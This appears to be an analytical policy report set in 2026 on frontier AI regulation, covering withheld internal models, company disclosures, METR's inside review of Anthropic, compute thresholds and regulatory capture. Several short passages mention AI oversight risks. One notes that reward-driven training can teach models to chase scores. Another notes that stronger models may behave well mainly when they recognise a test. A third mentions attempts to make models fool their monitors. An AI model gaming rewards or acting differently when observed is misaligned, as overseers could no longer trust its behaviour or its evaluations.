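Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) gives the date of Astra's release. Most of these figures are minimums, because a company that announces a result on 1 August has been using the model for some time. The sample is also skewed, because outsiders learn about an internal model only when its developer has something to announce or is about to sell it.

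GPT-5.6's restricted preview took up 13 days of a gap of at least 44, or at most 30%. This is a rough limit on the government's share of the delay, which could be larger if the earlier month of government briefings also held up the launch, or smaller if OpenAI would have staggered the release anyway.

Even after general release, Fable 5 blocks many cybersecurity requests that Mythos 5 will answer. In this one field, Anthropic deliberately kept a gap between what its staff and the public could use after 1 July.

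### Pressure to release

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of June trying to get their models to customers, and neither behaved as if it wanted an excuse to keep its best model in-house. Anthropic turned down the government's request to pause and brought Fable 5 back the day after the controls ended. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public two days after announcing the release date.

Competition also limits how long one company's restraint can last. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, three months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners. Sol's safeguards block much of its hacking ability, but after that release Anthropic would have gained less by withholding a model of similar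 strength.

Commercial pressure can also favour restricted release. RUSI notes that giving the US government early access can help a company win contracts and keep out competitors, and that the benefits of trusted-partner status may outweigh the drawbacks. A developer might therefore accept a restricted launch willingly, even if it complains in public.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Episode | Who had access | Main cause | Internal use |
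|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Staff and Glasswing partners | Anthropic's own safety judgement | Continued, heavily |
| Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | No customers | Discretionary government order | Barred for foreign staff; unknown for American staff |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | No customers until 26 June, then approved American organisations | The same order | Barred for foreign staff until 26 June |
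| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | Staff and about 20 companies | Government request, on top of OpenAI's own caution | Continued |
| Research models used for mathematics | Staff | Unknown; cost is plausible | Continued |
| Cryptography findings, December | A restricted group | Security, after talks with the government | No pause announced |

None of these is a documented case of a frontier-specific statute leading a developer to withhold a model. Neither company gave commercial advantage as its reason either, but companies have little to gain by admitting to that motive, so its absence from the table is weaker evidence than the absence of statutes.

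The evidence for why a model was withheld is much stronger in some cases than in others. Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of an order and returned a day after the government lifted it, so there is hardly any doubt that the order was the cause. For Mythos Preview, the main evidence is Anthropic's account of its reasoning, supported by the company's later actions. For the research models, there is no clear explanation to check.

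Four cases are also too few to show that statutes rarely matter. If statutes caused a quarter of all decisions to withhold a model, four cases picked at random would still include none caused by a statute about 32% of the time. And these cases are far from random, because they all made the news. A company that quietly dropped a planned launch after talking to its lawyers might never appear in such a list.

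Clearer rules might have shortened some of the delays. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. If the government had published its criteria, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against them before launch. But a statute with a slow approval procedure could just as easily have kept both models off the market for longer than the improvised restrictions in June did.

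A model on sale in the United States but held back in the European Union would be better evidence of a statute's effect. Fable 5 does not fit that description, because Anthropic restored it everywhere on the same day. Some European organisations had to wait for Mythos, but Anthropic's choice of partners and, later, the American export order caused that delay.

The first half of 2026 was also a weak test of the AI Act, because the European Commission could not fine providers until August. A delay after then would be better evidence, but only if the developer's reasons were clear, because European privacy and competition law can also delay a launch and neither is specific to frontier AI.

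## What developers disclose, and how their models sit against compute thresholds

Companies announced most of the models they withheld in 2026, which is how the public knows about them. Concealment is harder to study because companies don't announce it. Researchers can still check whether what developers publish, or what they cut from outside reviews, changed after frontier-specific laws took effect.

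### Scores for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies' openness that researchers have repeated over several years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators covering how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. The team collects evidence on each company, awards a point for each indicator it satisfies, and discusses the scores with the company. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, because the Claude 4 system card lists sources such as public web pages and paid contractors.

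| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies, including facts not public before | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from some companies; the team's own search for six others | 40.7 |

Part of the fall in scores in 2025 comes from changes in the index's method rather than greater secrecy. For the 2024 edition, companies were asked to write reports, which each revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek that had never taken part. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the comparison because of these changes.

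The newcomers don't account for all of the drop, however. Amazon lost 2 points between the two editions, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, an average loss of 15.5. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much compute it used to train its model. It reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

Frontier-specific laws probably had little to do with this, because SB 53 was not yet in force and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were only months old. The scores also don't separate frontier developers from everyone else. IBM scored 95; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle; and the image-generation company Midjourney tied with xAI for last with 14. Companies that signed the European Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters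 such as usage policies. But more open companies may also have been more willing to sign.

In October 2026 Exame was still reporting the 2025 edition as current, so the index cannot yet show whether companies became more or less open under SB 53. It could also miss hoarding, because it scores what a company discloses about its flagship model. A company could score very well while disclosing nothing about a stronger model that only its staff can use.

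### One framework for the law and another for the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but many had one before the law existed. By February 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, had listed policies from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document during 2025. So a framework on a company's website in 2026 is poor evidence that the law made the company more open.

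Anthropic has two such documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework written for SB 53 and its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI companies, argues that this shows Anthropic will prepare one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He worries that developers could game any law that requires risk reports, and that companies less careful than Anthropic would find it even easier.

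The company's conduct gives this some support. When Anthropic explained its decision on Mythos Preview, it discussed the Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2026 co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against the same policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The voluntary policy seems to be the one Anthropic uses to explain its decisions.

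Whether the charge is fair depends on how much the commitments differ, and Mowshowitz gives no example of a conflict between them. Anyone can read both documents, so having two is not in itself concealment. A developer could also have a legal reason to separate them. California can fine it for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53 but not for breaking a voluntary policy, so a cautious lawyer would put only the safest promises in the framework.

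That would still matter for enforcement. A company might promise in its voluntary policy to stop using a model for research after a certain test result, but promise in its legal framework only to review the result. If it reviewed the result and kept using the model for research, it would break its voluntary policy without breaking the law. A rule that makes promises legally enforceable can therefore lead a company to promise less in its legal framework, even if it hides nothing.

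### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised it for revealing a good deal that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. The company was less confident in that judgement than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for them to measure further improvement.

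By then METR was examining the same question from inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to a German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed the staff responsible. None of the state laws gives outsiders comparable access.

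METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and reveal whether redactions had removed evidence that those conclusions depended on. Anthropic did remove such evidence, including most of what METR considered most informative. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material removed. That is a serious loss, because bottlenecks would decide whether progress keeps accelerating. METR acknowledged that readers have to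 trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason involves safety as well as commercial interests, and an outsider can't easily tell how much weight each carried. Anthropic would have had both reasons even without AI regulation.

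Outsiders still learned several things they could not have worked out from released products. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated that number as very weak evidence, since it came from casual Slack polls, and one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

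The unreleased models also affected estimates of how much progress has accelerated. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a small public model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's equivalent estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed the increase to data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small relative to that interval. But Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace, an argument that the internal results make hard to maintain.

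According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a frontier developer's public account was milder than its own data. A legislator relying on the public report would have thought there was more time to act.

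This finding does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR (2026) had already judged that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Weak analysis could make a company underestimate its acceleration. Anthropic also invited the reviewers who found the problem and let them publish it. METR takes no payment for assessments but accepts model access from the companies it evaluates, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

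### Loss figures and the pressure of example

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of a series of its models, including an unreleased one, as part of chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's proposal for a common limit. A lower loss is better. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, which means that it typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 42%, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. At a loss of 0.76 the probability is about 47%. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, even though the improvement in probability looks modest.

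According to Zvi, Pachocki acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Microsoft then reported a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and divided the text into pieces the same way. Other companies divide text differently, so their raw figures would not be comparable.

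Critics then turned to Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained equivalent numbers, and argued that OpenAI's decision showed they could not be that commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz thought American securities law might stop Anthropic from answering before 14 December. The company had just sold shares to the public and was in the quiet period that follows, and investors might sue over a material figure missing from its prospectus. But Kaplan published loss curves for successive Claude models on 4 December.

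This sequence suggests that companies have some freedom to decide what is too sensitive to publish. Within weeks, pressure from a competitor's example brought out a type of data that no frontier-specific statute had. Such pressure may work only among companies that want a reputation for caution, though, and it lets each of them choose which measure to publish and when. Mowshowitz's worry about securities law also shows that a general law can discourage disclosure, and silence for that reason would not be evidence about the effect of frontier rules.

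Loss figures are a poor guide to what a finished model can do, since they cover only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart despite almost three years of progress, because most of the gains came from later stages of training.

### What outsiders still cannot see

Besides the loss curves, Anthropic has published figures on its internal use of AI, released in September 2026, from a platform on which more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once. Automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, according to Infobae. Out of more than a billion decisions, that comes to over 21,000, and the rate does not show how serious the blocked decisions were.

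The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models are a useful standard for judging published figures. The closest figures from Anthropic or METR often measure something slightly different from the proposed disclosures.

| Question | Nearest published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How independently do internal models work? | Claude led 26% of AI research and development work | How long models run before a person steps in |
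| Who checks changes to the training process? | Monitors blocked one in 47,000 agent decisions | The share of changes that a human expert reviews |
| How much computing power goes to internal models? | Safety work took 6% of research computing in one week of July | The split between internal and public models |
| How far ahead are internal models? | METR's estimates and Anthropic's loss curves | Scores on named tests at regular intervals |

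Charnock and colleagues also ask who has access to internal models, which uses the company forbids, and whether anyone has tried to train or prompt the models to fool their monitors. A regulator would need the answers to judge whether a withheld model was being handled carefully. Neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies that companies must supply this information.

The paper identifies one way regulation could encourage concealment. A company that disclosed that its models work with little human oversight might attract regulators' attention, so it has a reason to leave that out. Publishing only a summary would protect the company's reputation, but Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator who sees the full details may still find them worrying. They argue that a company is still better off discovering such problems before they cause an accident or an enforcement action. That seems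 right for a company that expects someone to find the problem eventually, but less persuasive for one that expects no inspection.

### Claude models below 10^26

Kaplan's post of 4 December was also unusual because it disclosed information about training compute, one of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive. Like McCandlish, he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in the three state laws. According to IT之家, many took far fewer.

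Anthropic is almost certainly still covered. One model above the threshold is enough for the state laws to apply, and "most" implies that at least one of the 2026 models was above it. Anthropic also wrote a framework for SB 53, which suggests it thinks the law applies to it. Even an old model or an abandoned training run would count, so a company could not escape coverage by making its later models smaller.

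A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whoever made it. State law therefore probably did not require the report for most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. Anthropic publishes system cards even for small models such as Haiku 5.5, so the public may have lost nothing, but it was relying more on the company's habits than on the statute. A very capable model below the threshold could also fall outside the summaries of risk from internal use that a covered company sends to the state.

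Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on which training stages are counted. The New York and Illinois laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and California's definition is essentially the same. If a developer spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on pretraining and 0.15 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, the total is 0.95 × 10^26, just below the threshold. Another 0.1 × 10^26 spent later on improving that model would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and make the improved version a frontier model, even though the improvement used relatively little compute. Kaplan's disclosure therefore settles the legal status of these models only if he counted all the stages that the statutes include.

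The disclosure makes much less difference in Europe, where the AI Act's threshold is 10^25. The model in this example would be at more than nine times that threshold. Some Claude models may be below 10^25, but "less than 10^26" does not show how many.

### Better algorithms or avoidance

A company can end up below a legal compute threshold without trying. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would need 0.9 × 10^26 in 2025 and 0.3 × 10^26 in 2026. The 2026 version would be as capable as the 2024 one but far below the threshold.

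This explanation fits METR's confident assessment that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The likely source is therefore better methods, many of them found with AI's help.

A company with better algorithms could still use 10^26 operations and get a better model, so something must make the larger run unattractive. That could be the law, but it could also be the other uses for computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, reversing the trend of every previous GPT model. Continuing the trend would have taken about 10^27 operations. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would occupy around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and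 run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found ways to improve a model after pretraining that took less compute.

OpenAI reduced its pretraining compute for GPT-5 for ordinary technical and economic reasons, and released the model in August 2025, the month before California's governor signed SB 53's compute threshold into law. This doesn't rule out that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold a year later, but it shows that developers can have reasons unrelated to the law for a smaller training run.

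Anthropic would also have gained very little by avoiding the threshold. It is covered anyway, so keeping one more model below 10^26 would spare it a transparency report that largely repeats its system cards. A company that has never crossed the threshold has a much stronger incentive to stay below it. Its first frontier model would make it a covered developer, so companies in that position are the first place to look for avoidance.

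The strongest sign that developers are avoiding a compute threshold would be a cluster of models just below it and a gap just above it. Economists look for the same pattern around legal thresholds in other industries. Suppose a regulator knew the training compute of 20 models, and that without any law they would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27. About one model should then fall just below the threshold, between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^26, and about one just above it, between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^26. Four or more would fall in the lower band by chance only about 1.4% of the time. If the upper band were also empty, avoidance would be hard to dismiss.

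If better algorithms explain the lower compute, training compute should fall by varying amounts rather than cluster near 0.95 × 10^26. Kaplan's remark that many models used far less than the threshold counts against avoidance, since a company that only wanted to escape the law would have no reason to stay so far below it.

If developers are avoiding the thresholds, the avoidance should appear after a law passes, or once companies expect it to pass, and should be stronger among large developers, because smaller ones have few duties to escape. A sudden change in how a company counts its compute would also be suspicious, especially if the new method left out a stage of training and the total fell from just above the threshold to just below it.

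Outsiders can't currently run this test properly because developers rarely publish exact compute totals. Kaplan's statement only places models below or, by implication, above the threshold, so it can't reveal a cluster. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring every large developer to confidentially report the compute used for each significant model, including models below the threshold. Even then, there are so few frontier models that only fairly blatant avoidance would show up.

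### Limits that redirect training

A company that wants to stay below a limit may not have to build a weaker model. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of around 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5.

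The shift could also make models less safe. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more extensive pretraining showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that relationship is real, a limit on pretraining might restrict the safer part of training. Kaplan cautioned that stronger models are better at recognising tests, so they may score better partly because they behave well when observed. He also works for a company that would have to obey the limit, although the alternatives he favours, which resemble Amodei's proposed legislation, are not lenient.

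His warning applies less directly to the state compute thresholds, which include reinforcement learning. A developer would gain nothing under those laws by moving operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the total would stay the same. It could gain by using more computing power each time the finished model answers a question, since that computing power is not part of training. Bengio and colleagues list this technique among the recent sources of improvement. A developer could therefore keep a model's training below 10^26 operations and run it for longer on each question, and a company with plenty of chips could give its own staff the longest runs.

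## Whether frontier capability is concentrating in fewer firms

Critics of frontier regulation expect that only the companies already at the top will be able to afford to stay there. This would be more serious than developers training smaller models to stay below a threshold, because those developers would still be competing. The critics call it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Capability would become concentrated in fewer firms even if no company withheld or concealed anything.

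### The capture argument

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had just supported California's SB 53. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Sacks responded in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without a law if they want to, and they don't need evaluators to police competitors who are not at the frontier.

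Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US competition and consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar argument that month. Speaking for himself, he objected to companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also accused the established companies of trying to shape the rules.

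Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits, a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a startup cannot, with legal liability, which grows with what a product does. A large developer should therefore prefer audits. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that demanding certification would require. Their leaders have each published a plan for regulating the frontier, and Amodei's would let a federal agency block a release. The companies can also influence later rules. AI Central points out that signatories of the White House accord would be helping to write any law based on it.

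The Townhall column names Meta as the competitor most at risk, but also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year. This undermines the column's case, because Meta could easily afford audit fees. A rule that made it harder to publish model weights could hurt Meta, but through a different mechanism than fixed costs.

Ferguson had sounded less worried about AI developers in August. He called competition among them "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw the main danger in chips, power and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers that depend on it. The two sets of remarks are compatible, because a market that is competitive today can still be vulnerable to a badly designed rule.

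### What the thresholds exempt

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. His reply is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 burdens small companies now, because most of the law's duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

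Critics answer that a successful startup will not stay exempt. None of the statutes estimates the cost of compliance, but as a rough illustration, suppose it takes 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, or $10 million in total. That is 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, of which $10 million is about 0.015%. The burden is about 130 times heavier relative to revenue for the smaller company, as the capture argument predicts, but 2% would rarely decide whether a company tries to reach the frontier.

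The same $10 million is a larger share of the cost of training. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours if each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $56 million, so compliance would add 18%. That somewhat overstates the burden, because the $56 million excludes researchers' pay, experiments and failed runs, and the $10 million covers a whole year, during which a company may train several models.

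European law is harder on small developers. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the Act has no revenue test. On the same assumptions, the computing for a training run of that size would cost about $5.6 million, roughly half the assumed $10 million cost of compliance. A small laboratory could therefore have a reason to stay below the threshold. However, the $10 million is only an illustration, and a small company with one model could probably comply for less.

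The Californian threshold can also discourage a company from growing just past it. Suppose a frontier developer with $490 million in revenue is offered a $20 million contract on which it would make $6 million. Taking the contract would raise its revenue to $510 million, and the next year it would have to spend $10 million on compliance. It would do better to refuse, unless it expected to grow well beyond the threshold anyway. This should therefore matter most to slow-growing companies, which are unlikely to be the next challengers at the frontier.

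Compliance costs could become prohibitive if the law required what the leading companies already do voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is around 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be 40% of the revenue of a company that had just become a large frontier developer. No current law requires spending on this scale. But if a future regulator treated such a contract as normal practice, an ordinary-sounding duty to have "adequate" outside evaluation could keep out nearly everyone else. This is a much more plausible route to regulatory capture than the short reports that states require today.

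### Counting the developers near the frontier

If regulation were already concentrating the industry, fewer developers should have models close to the best. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. It can be used to count the developers whose best model was within eight points of the leader. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

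| Date | Leading score | Developers within eight points | Number within five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 150.0 | OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek | 4 |
| End of December 2025 | 154.2 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | 3 |
| End of May 2026 | 159.4 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot | 4 |

The count falls from six to five, a change too small to mean much. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, each qualified by less than 0.3 points, and the uncertainty range for a single model is often more than ten points wide. The counts are also minimums, because they would omit a developer with a strong model that Epoch had not scored.

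Changes in which firms are in the leading group are more informative. Meta joined in April 2026 with Muse Spark, after SB 53 had taken effect and the AI Act's duties had begun to apply. Legal costs did not stop it, but critics never expected the rules to exclude a company of Meta's size.

These scores also don't support Sacks's description of a duopoly. In May, Google and Meta, like Anthropic, were within five points of OpenAI. Scores in a November ranking by another organisation, Artificial Analysis, were more spread out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta came in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered the Chinese models' relative scores, so the two rankings can't be combined to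 show a trend.

### How far open-weight models trail

Counting the leading developers doesn't show how quickly everyone else gets a similar capability. Open-weight models are a useful measure of this because developers can't easily withdraw a capability once the weights are public.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days (about five months) behind.

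Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The one-month increase is small, and although it coincided with the first months of SB 53, the law imposes nothing that would obviously slow an open developer in China.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent figures, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

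Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking ability. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's separate cyber index in October 2026 and scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that it matched a closed model released four months before it on narrow tasks and one released seven months before it on longer simulated attacks. The institute's internal tests of earlier open models had found a gap of six to ten months.

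| Source | Ability | Date of result | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

None of this suggests that the frontier is pulling away from the rest of the industry. But the figures probably overstate open models' abilities slightly, since developers can train towards public tests and a general score can hide weaknesses in particular skills. In Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, for instance, open models were about seven months behind.

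The figures also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, so they leave out the time its developer had it in-house. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, but Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a model with similar general abilities, since 24 February. Measured from that earlier date, Ergo's lag grows from six months to more than nine (282 days). Withholding models can therefore increase concentration even if the gap between public models stays the same.

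### American companies and Chinese models

Frontier rules could also shift AI use to developers the rules don't cover. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party provides some evidence. The committees' Republican chairmen, who published the findings in November 2026, concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, customisable and close to frontier performance. They also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

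*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said closed models gave it limited flexibility. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which required access to the weights.

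Regulation is not among those reasons, which is unsurprising because the state laws place their duties on a model's developer, so Airbnb has no extra duties whichever model it uses. The rules could affect its choice only by making American models more expensive or harder to get. The investigation found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. If Anthropic passed the whole $200 million a year for its evaluator on to customers, its prices would rise by about 0.3%, so compliance costs are far too small to explain the price difference.

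Restrictions on access are a more plausible cause. A business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June had good reason to want a model it could run on its own computers, although an export order caused that loss.

It is hard to judge how much open-weight models are used. In August 2026, they processed 60% of the tokens (short pieces of text) in American requests through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models. Most of these open models were Chinese. If closed models cost 30 times as much per token, open models would bring in only about 5% of the money. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to switch models. However, its records leave out companies that run open models themselves, so they could understate use across the economy. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, another company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens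 a day in August, about twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

Chinese open models are largely outside the frontier rules because of their size as well as their origin. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the European threshold and far below the American one of 10^26. Anysphere could train Kimi K2.5 further with 16 times as much computation as Moonshot used before the total reached the American threshold. An American startup could do the same with a small model of its own, so the laws do not favour Chinese developers as such. The federal approach, however, leaves a gap for open models, because the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly do not cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,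 it didn’t*.

The shift could also reverse. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The chairmen want to ban such models from federal systems and contract work. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Chinese developers would be withholding those models from American users.

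### Computing power, talent and export controls

The leading companies have the heaviest obligations under frontier rules, while most open-weight developers behind them have much lighter ones. Compliance costs can't explain why an exempt company is behind. At most, the rules may give the leaders some other advantage, such as a reputation for safety that helps them win government contracts.

Computing power is a better explanation. On the earlier assumptions, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would have cost only about $3 million, but a developer also has to pay for experiments beforehand and for the chips that serve customers afterwards. Talent is hard to separate from computing power, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company with more chips can offer them better work as well as more money.

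American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips, whatever those developers do about safety. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu (Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, allegedly delayed releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips in other Asian countries. Leading American developers have also made their models harder to distil. The outlet estimates that the two measures together could widen Chinese developers' lag behind American ones to nine months. If that happens in 2027, just after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, people could easily mistake it for an effect of those laws.

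Export controls are meant to concentrate capability, at least at the level of countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies need the largest possible lead over autocracies to slow down safely. An American developer that wants safety rules may therefore support measures that hold back its cheapest competitors. This gives the capture argument some support that compliance costs alone do not, although the same measures could be justified on security grounds even if no American company gained from them.

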